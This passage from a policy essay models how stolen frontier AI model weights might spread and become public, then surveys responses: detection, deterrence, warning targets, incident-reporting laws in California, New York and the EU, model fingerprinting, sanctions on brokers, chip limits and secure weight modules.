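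The two-day average includes a small chance of losing several months, which could be serious if the model were good at something very harmful. The average also depends heavily on the lag. If governments stopped the release of strong open-weight models for ten years, then at the two original rates the public would get the stolen model an average of 3.4 years before the ban ended. The leak would have much longer to happen, even though the thief would be no more careless than before.

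### Grimes and the rate at which people leak

The best-known attempt to put a number on leaks is Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. David Robert Grimes, a scientist at Oxford, wanted to test whether thousands of people could have faked the moon landings without anyone talking. He assumed that each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a year, by accident or on purpose. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

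1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

For small groups, the part in brackets after *t* is very nearly *N* × *p*, so twice as many people leak twice as often.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that were exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and calculated *p* from that. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, and the FBI case gave a value 60 times higher. Even at the lowest value, at most 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure.

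The estimate drew heavy criticism. Within days, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes had used a formula for groups of constant size on groups that shrink as members die. His graphs therefore showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk at each moment. The main conclusions stood, because they assumed a constant number of people. Grimes used the corrected formula in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

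The correction matters for stolen weights because the number of holders changes, although it grows instead of shrinking. The corrected formula still overestimates the chance of publication if it uses the average number of holders at each moment. With the rates used above, it then gives 80 per cent within ten years instead of 69. A few histories with a great many holders raise the average, but the model can be published only once in each. The average also hides the 14 per cent of cases in which the first thief passes the file to nobody in ten years.

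Grimes's data are a bigger problem than his algebra. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that Grimes had only three cases, all American and all large, and guessed how many people were involved in each. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. He deliberately chose a high number to keep *p* low and give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, but if only 300 people had known, the same six years of secrecy would give a *p* 100 times higher. In the comments on the journal's website, the paper's editor, Chris Bauch, defended three estimates as better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that there were too few observations to support any conclusion.

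The three estimates do little to narrow down the chance that stolen weights will be published. If 500 people in a state's programme could copy the file, Grimes's lowest and highest values of *p* would put *b* at 0.002 and 0.12 per year. With *a* still at 0.2, the chance of publication within ten years would range from 6 to 90 per cent.

The leaks Grimes studied are also of a different kind. Someone can expose a surveillance programme by talking to a reporter, but telling a reporter that the state had stolen a model would not give anyone the model. To publish the weights, someone would have to get hundreds of gigabytes out of a guarded building. The leak rate for weights should therefore be lower for the same *N*. The useful point in Grimes's work is that risk grows with the number of people who have access.

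### Shorter-lived secrets and the months between Coruna's users

Grimes treats *p* as constant, but it may have risen over the years. Peter Swire, a law professor who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance after the Snowden leaks, argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that intelligence secrets which once lasted 25 or 50 years now come out much sooner. In a preview of the paper, published under the same title in Just Security, he attributes this to cheap computing, a change in the people who keep the secrets, and new methods of spying.

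Leakers can now upload files themselves. They once needed a newspaper, and the government could ask its editors to wait, as it did with a story on warrantless wiretaps that the New York Times held until December 2005. Agencies also rely on contractors and programmers who may feel little loyalty to them. Swire found nobody in the intelligence community who considered Snowden a whistleblower, while a leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 per cent of its employees would. Spies who once listened from outside a country's borders now break into computers, where the victim may notice them.

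Swire gives examples and reasons but no measured half-life. If secrets did have a half-life, the rate *b* would equal 0.69 divided by that half-life in years. A half-life of 25 years gives a *b* of about 0.03, and a half-life of two years gives about 0.35. With *a* at 0.2, going from the longer half-life to the shorter one would raise the chance of publication within six months from 1.4 to about 17 per cent.

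However, some of what Swire describes belongs under *a*. He notes that Soviet spies leaked secrets to the other side, not to the public. His main example is the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed the records of 22 million people to hackers. The theft became front-page news, but no full copy of the records is known to have appeared in public. Stolen weights could also stay private, in which case the developer would know about the theft but the capability floor would not have moved.

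The iPhone exploit kit Coruna is a rare case of private spread with dated sightings. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw its first known user in February 2025, a second in July and a third in December. The kit therefore had one known user for five months and two for the next five, which adds up to 1.25 user-years. Two new users appeared in that time, so *a* is 2 divided by 1.25, or 1.6 per year, eight times the illustrative rate.

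The figure is rough, since Google may have noticed the users late or out of order, and an outdated kit may change hands faster than a new one. Even if stolen weights spread as fast as Coruna, the chance of publication within six months would rise only from 2.6 to 3.7 per cent. There would be about two private holders by then instead of one, and each would be unlikely to publish.

### Secrets that stayed secret

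Relying only on known cases makes leaks look faster and more certain than they are, because cases that stayed secret are left out. Coruna is on record because it spread and somebody noticed, Grimes's three cases because they were exposed, and the known leaks of AI models because somebody posted the weights.

The error can be large. If 100 thieves each held a stolen file, never passed it on, and published at a rate of 0.05 per year, about 39 would have published after ten years, with an average wait of 4.6 years. An observer who knew only about those 39 might conclude that each thief publishes at a rate of one in 4.6 years, or about 0.22 per year, which is more than four times the true rate. To estimate the rate correctly, the observer would also have to count the ten years that each of the other 61 thieves went without publishing.

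Grimes admits that relying on exposed secrets may have made his *p* too high, but thinks his other choices lowered it by more. Using the largest plausible figures for the number of people involved may have lowered it. But it is unclear whether this outweighs the effect of relying on exposed secrets, because nobody knows how many programmes of the same size stayed secret.

RAND's study of zero-day exploits used a better sample, a private collection that included exploits still in secret use. Threatpost quotes Lillian Ablon, the lead author, as calling the study the first not limited to flaws that somebody had already discovered. More than half of the exploits were still secret on 1 March 2017, according to SecurityWeek, and The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted ten years or more. A list of exposed exploits would have left out many of the longest-lived ones.

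The study also shows that a yearly rate may be a poor guide to shorter periods. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year but less than 1 per cent within 90 days, which is lower than a steady rate would give. In slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Ablon warns that the choice of interval can change the result significantly. The figures themselves don't apply to model weights, because an exploit can lose its secrecy when someone else finds the same flaw, whereas nobody will arrive at the same trillion weights by chance.

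Stolen files can also spread privately long before anyone publishes them. When the source code of Windows XP appeared online in September 2020, the person who posted it claimed that hackers had been privately sharing many of the files for years, as The Hacker News (2020) reported. Sophos, a security company, had heard similar rumours and thought it unlikely that one hacker had suddenly obtained everything from a single archive at Microsoft. An anonymous claim and rumours are weak evidence, but if they are true, the code had a high *a* and a low *b* for years, and outsiders saw only the eventual publication.

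Public dumps are easy to see, so the share of known thefts that end in one is higher than the true share. Most private transfers go unrecorded because they are hard to see, and the few that surface, like Coruna's, tend to be unusually fast or careless.

### Which assumptions matter most

Some holders are more likely to publish than others. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* borrows a term from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have much to gain and little to lose by exposing it. An angry engineer at a contractor may be in that position, while an intelligence officer facing prison probably isn't. Suppose half of all holders never publish and the other half publish at twice the original rate. The average rate is the same, but the chance of publication within ten years falls from 69 to 63 per cent, because some chains contain only holders who never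 publish.

The chance falls much further, to 43 per cent, if the holders are either all discreet or all careless and nobody knows which. A file that changes hands often enough will eventually reach a careless holder if holders differ independently, but it may never do so if they all share the same habits.

Shared weaknesses are likely, since many holders would run the stolen model with the same software. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool, caught by Symantec with a decoy server, that searches the internet for AI models anyone can reach. One scanner can find nearly all of them because most AI software uses the same interface. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from outside. These attackers wanted free use of the models, not the weights, and a careful spy agency would keep its servers offline.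 But a flaw in popular software for running models could expose several careless holders in the same week. Leaks would then come in clusters separated by long quiet periods.

The rates should also rise with the number of staff and sites that have the file. A state that copies the weights to ten sites instead of one could have rates up to ten times higher. A holder who values being the only one with the model can lower the rates.

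There may also be more than one initial thief. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports, citing unnamed sources, several states could steal the same weights separately. With three independent thieves, the chance that all three chains stay private is *S*³.

The table compares these changes. Each row alters one thing and leaves the rest at *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05.

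| Assumption | Public within six months | Public within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 2.6% | 69% |
| No holder passes the file on | 2.5% | 39% |
| Half of holders never publish, half publish twice as often | 2.6% | 63% |
| The same, but all holders are of one kind | 2.6% | 43% |
| Three separate first thieves | 7.6% | 97% |
| Both rates ten times higher for everyone | 33% | Nearly 100% |
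| First thief's rates ten times lower | 0.3% | 11% |
| First thief intends to publish, after ten weeks on average | 92% | Nearly 100% |

The chance of publication depends most on the first thief's behaviour. Within six months, it ranges from 0.3 per cent for a thief who guards the file closely to 92 per cent for one who wants it public. Private spread hardly matters over so short a time. Doubling *a* raises the six-month chance only from 2.6 to 2.7 per cent, while doubling *b* raises it to 5.1 per cent. Over ten years the two have similar effects, and the chance is 91 per cent with *a* doubled and 86 per cent with *b* doubled.

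A careful first thief also delays any further spread, because nobody else can pass on or publish a file that has never left its first holder. A state has less reason to be careful once open-weight models have caught up, so its *b* would start very low and rise with time. A constant rate therefore probably overstates the danger before open-weight models catch up and understates it afterwards, when publication would matter least.

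## What can still be done after the first theft?

Nobody can make sure that a stolen copy is gone, but whether the weights become public in the following months depends largely on what the first thief does. The developer and its government therefore have the most to gain from acting while only that thief has the weights, provided they know about the theft.

### Finding out about the theft

To detect a theft, a developer can measure how much data leaves its network, record every program that reads the weights, and store decoy files that no employee has a reason to open. These measures may fail if the thief can alter the records or is an insider whose job includes copying weights. The developer might then learn of the loss only from a defector, a friendly intelligence service or an outsider's tip, as Anthropic did in the Mythos incident. Its most urgent task is to find and close the route the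 thief used, because otherwise the thief can return to steal the next model.

Gekker and colleagues list model theft among the incidents that existing response plans mostly don't cover. They recommend rehearsing a theft and preparing instructions for the people who would have to respond. The steps they suggest for AI companies include withdrawing API access, freezing further training and returning to an earlier, safe version of the model. These steps would help against an intruder who is still in the system or has tampered with the model, but they have no effect on a copy that has already been stolen.

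### Warning the thief

The victim's government could tell the thief's government privately that it knows about the theft. The thief would then expect to be the first suspect if the weights appeared in public, and so would have a reason to guard them and not share them. A public accusation would also alert possible targets, but other intelligence services would learn from it where to find a copy. Either approach may reveal how the victim found out.

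If the victim imposes its harshest penalties for the theft itself, it has no stronger threat left to deter the thief from passing the weights on. Gekker and colleagues want the United States to tailor its responses to different hostile acts, such as theft and sabotage. The government could extend this idea by punishing a state more severely for sharing or publishing a stolen model than for keeping it. Gekker and colleagues also point out that the United States can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public, and that declaring AI systems strategic assets may draw attention to their value and weakness.

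Such threats have had limited success. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer companies, but the decline had begun in mid-2014. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. The agreement also covered only future thefts, not secrets already taken.

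### Helping the thief guard its copy

The United States did not want Pakistan to have nuclear weapons, but it later helped Pakistan protect them. Pakistan's uranium programme began with designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million since 2001 to help Pakistan secure its nuclear arsenal, with support that included helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. The United States decided not to share the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from using its own weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden off switch.

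A government that had stolen weights would probably be even more suspicious of an offer of help, since accepting it would mean admitting the theft. Published advice avoids this problem, because a thief can follow RAND's recommendations for protecting weights without talking to the victim.

Helping is in the victim's interest only if

*d* × *H* > *B*

Here *d* is the reduction in the chance that the weights become public, *H* is the harm that publication would do, and *B* is the harm from making the thief's copy safer to use, since better security may encourage the thief to give the model to more of its agencies. In the illustrative calculation of how stolen weights spread, making the first thief ten times as careful reduced the chance of publication within six months from 2.6 to 0.3 per cent. If an open-weight model would catch up by then, *H* would have to be more than 40 times *B* to justify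 helping. Over ten years without strong open-weight releases, the same increase in care reduced the chance from 69 to 11 per cent, so *H* would have to be only more than about 1.7 times *B*. Helping a thief therefore makes little sense while open-weight models follow closely, and much more sense if governments stop the release of such models.

None of the projects that Gekker and colleagues list under deterrence involves such help. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues considered a related question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They thought rivals could work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify each other's commitments, but were not discussing stolen models.

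### Warning possible targets

Nobody can patch a stolen model, but a warning gives people time to repair what it could attack, just as Microsoft patched Windows before the release of EternalBlue. The developer has the same model as the thief, so it can also use the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the software makers, even without knowing what the thief is planning.

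Two searches with the same model may find different flaws, so the developer should search repeatedly. Suppose that one search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw. Ten independent searches would find it with a probability of

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

A model tends to miss the same things each time it searches, so the searches would not be fully independent. But the thief's copy would tend to miss those things too, unless the thief improved it. A developer with large data centres can also search more often than most thieves. Repairs are likely to be the bottleneck, especially for software that volunteers maintain or that runs on equipment nobody updates.

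### Who has to be told

The law does little to ensure that anyone is warned. California's SB 53 (reproduced by the AI law database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

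A developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, this shorter deadline doesn't apply to a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, because such a theft is not a critical safety incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the reports are meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The theft of a dangerous model seems to be such an event even before anyone uses the model.

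New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature first passed required developers to report stolen weights if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The amendment in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that condition with California's condition of death or bodily injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

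The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. They must do so within five days, and such breaches include the exfiltration of weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the same deadline and says the reports go to the EU's AI Office. The code binds only the developers that sign it. Others may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

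| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operated in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk, from companies that sign |
| When a theft of weights is reportable | It results in death or bodily injury | It results in death or bodily injury | It is a serious cybersecurity breach |
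| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that it happened | 5 days |

Both states also require developers to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a stolen model in a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage but injured no one, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the theft under either law.

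These duties require developers to inform public authorities, not software makers or hospitals. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, and it avoids alerting other thieves to the copy, but somebody still has to decide to warn the people at risk.

### Tracing copies by their fingerprints

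Once several people have the weights, investigators need to recognise the model wherever it appears. A developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect service gives the same answer, it is probably running that model. Investigators only need to be able to send prompts to the service, but the test can fail if the holder has changed the model or alters users' prompts before passing them on.

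Fingerprinting methods vary greatly in how well their fingerprints survive changes to a model. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several after further training on ordinary instructions and answers. One fingerprint, Chain&Hash, disappeared completely, while *KinGuard*'s own remained detectable and also survived merging the model with a mathematics model. In *EverTracer* (2025), some older fingerprints also fell to a success rate of zero after further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived both further training and rounding of the weights.

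A fingerprint may withstand one kind of change but not another. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints from ProFlingo, an earlier method, survived merging and further training better than pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends testing fingerprints against all these changes. Most favourable results come from a method's own inventors, who had no reason to try as hard to remove the fingerprint as a state would.

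Investigators who get hold of the suspect file can compare the weights themselves. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) calculates how widely the numbers vary in each of the model's large tables, or matrices:

σ = √(average of (weight − mean weight)²)

The pattern of σ from one layer to the next tends to persist through further training. The paper suggests on this evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model may derive from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei denied this. The match is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that one model derives from the other, because models with similar designs and training could also have similar patterns.

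Someone who knows about this test can try to defeat it. In some parts of a model, doubling every number in one matrix and halving every number in the next changes both values of σ but not the model's answers. *SELF* (2025) uses other properties of the matrices and is meant to withstand such transformations. It could still recognise a version of Llama 2 that had been trained so much further that it had become much worse, and a thief gains little if disguising the model means ruining it.

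Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Membership is Ownership*, propose a test for image generators that leaves the model unchanged. The developer keeps some of the training images secret, then checks whether the suspect model reconstructs them unusually well. Suppose the developer has 5,000 secret images and sets a threshold that an unrelated model would pass on about 250 of them, or 5 per cent. If the suspect model passed on 330, the probability of that happening by chance would be below one in a million. The test also requires the suspect model to differ clearly from unrelated ones. The court or expert running the test needs full access to the suspect model, and the method isn't designed to catch someone who trains a new model from scratch.

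The main weakness of tracing is that it requires access. A spy agency that runs the model on an isolated server will not hand over the file or answer an investigator's questions. Fingerprints are more useful against a company that sells access or a person who posts a disguised copy. Fingerprints identify the model but not who passed it on. A developer could mark each internal copy differently, which would at least show where the leak began, but a thief with two copies could compare them to find the marks.

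### Sanctions on brokers

In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought hacking tools from Peter Williams. CyberScoop reports that the Treasury acted on the day Williams was sentenced and also sanctioned a second broker of zero-day exploits. Such sanctions freeze any property the target has within US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with the target. Foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges may also avoid the target so that they can keep doing business with the United States.

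Similar sanctions could make it harder for a broker in stolen weights to pay insiders. Williams received cryptocurrency and used some of the proceeds to buy luxury goods, so he depended on others to accept or exchange the cryptocurrency. But the Treasury acted after he had sold the tools, and sanctions cannot get them back. A broker with customers in Russia may also have little need for American banks.

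A sanctioned business can survive for years. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2022, yet it continued to handle large sums until American and European police seized its websites and servers in March 2025. A successor called Grinex soon took over many of its customers. Sanctions would probably be better at deterring a potential seller with a salary and a house in the United States than at stopping a broker protected by a state. They would do nothing against an ally or an activist who passes the weights on for free.

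### Limits on clouds and chips

Governments can also make it harder to run a stolen model on a large scale. A cloud company could suspend a customer if the developer provided evidence of stolen weights, or check the files on its servers for known fingerprints. But customers have good reasons for not wanting their provider to inspect their private models. Confidential computing can prevent such inspection because, as Gekker and colleagues explain, even the cloud company's own administrators cannot see the protected data. Developers can use this technology to protect their weights, but a thief could also use it to hide a stolen copy.

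Limits on the number of chips don't require anyone to inspect the model, but they have to be very low to stop a small group. The US rule of November 2026 sets its limit at the equivalent of about 760 H200 chips, enough for 95 servers with eight chips each. If each server could run 50 AI agents at once, a group just below the limit could run 4,750 agents. A lower limit would affect thousands of ordinary businesses, and a state with its own data centres could ignore it.

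Chip makers could instead build hardware that blocks unauthorised models. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined a related idea for RAND in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). Under their scheme, a chip would need a renewable licence to keep working at full capacity. This would limit how much anyone could compute with the chip, but it would not detect whether the weights were stolen. To block stolen weights, the chip would have to require an approved digital signature for every model, including those that students and small companies train themselves.

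Games consoles work in this way, and their record is mixed. In December 2010 hackers showed that a mistake in how Sony signed PlayStation 3 software let them calculate the secret key and sign their own programs. Even if new chips had no such flaw, the millions of AI chips already in use could still run stolen weights. In August 2025 Nvidia also publicly opposed building off switches into its chips, partly because hackers might find and use them.

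### Locking the weights to the hardware

A secure weight module would prevent the weights from running anywhere except on authorised hardware. In the design Gekker and colleagues describe, the weights stay in a tamper-resistant device that also does all the arithmetic. Users can send questions and receive answers, but the device has no operating system and no command for reading out the weights. It would erase its contents if someone tried to break it open.

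Several parts of this design do not yet exist. Engineers would have to build a specialised AI chip, fit it into the protected enclosure and find a way to update it without weakening the protection. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years, and they consider the complete module several years away from production. They suggest aiming for a speed loss of less than 10 per cent. Users could still attempt distillation, so the device would also have to limit what its answers reveal.

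The module could make future thefts much harder, including a second theft from the same developer if it used the module for the stolen model's successor. The module cannot lock weights that have already been stolen unencrypted, because those still run on ordinary chips.

### After the weights are public

Removing the weights from major hosts mainly slows casual users, since others can find the file elsewhere. It can also deprive newcomers of the installation guides and smaller versions that usually appear alongside a popular model.

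Giving defenders early use of the developer's own model has more potential. The nearest precedent is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected companies in April 2026, but Anthropic could choose and prepare them in advance. After a theft, the developer would have to make the same arrangements in a hurry, without knowing how much time was left.

While the weights were private, each additional partner would increase the risk of outsiders getting access to the model, as happened with Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Once anyone could download the weights, keeping qualified defenders away from the official model would offer little protection. The developer could then give many more defenders access and relax filters that block legitimate security work. Hospitals and small software makers could use the official model without installing a stolen copy or buying servers, though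 many would still need money and skilled staff to act on what it found.

Early use would help less against biological dangers, because most countermeasures to them take much longer than a software update. Preparation has to begin before the theft.
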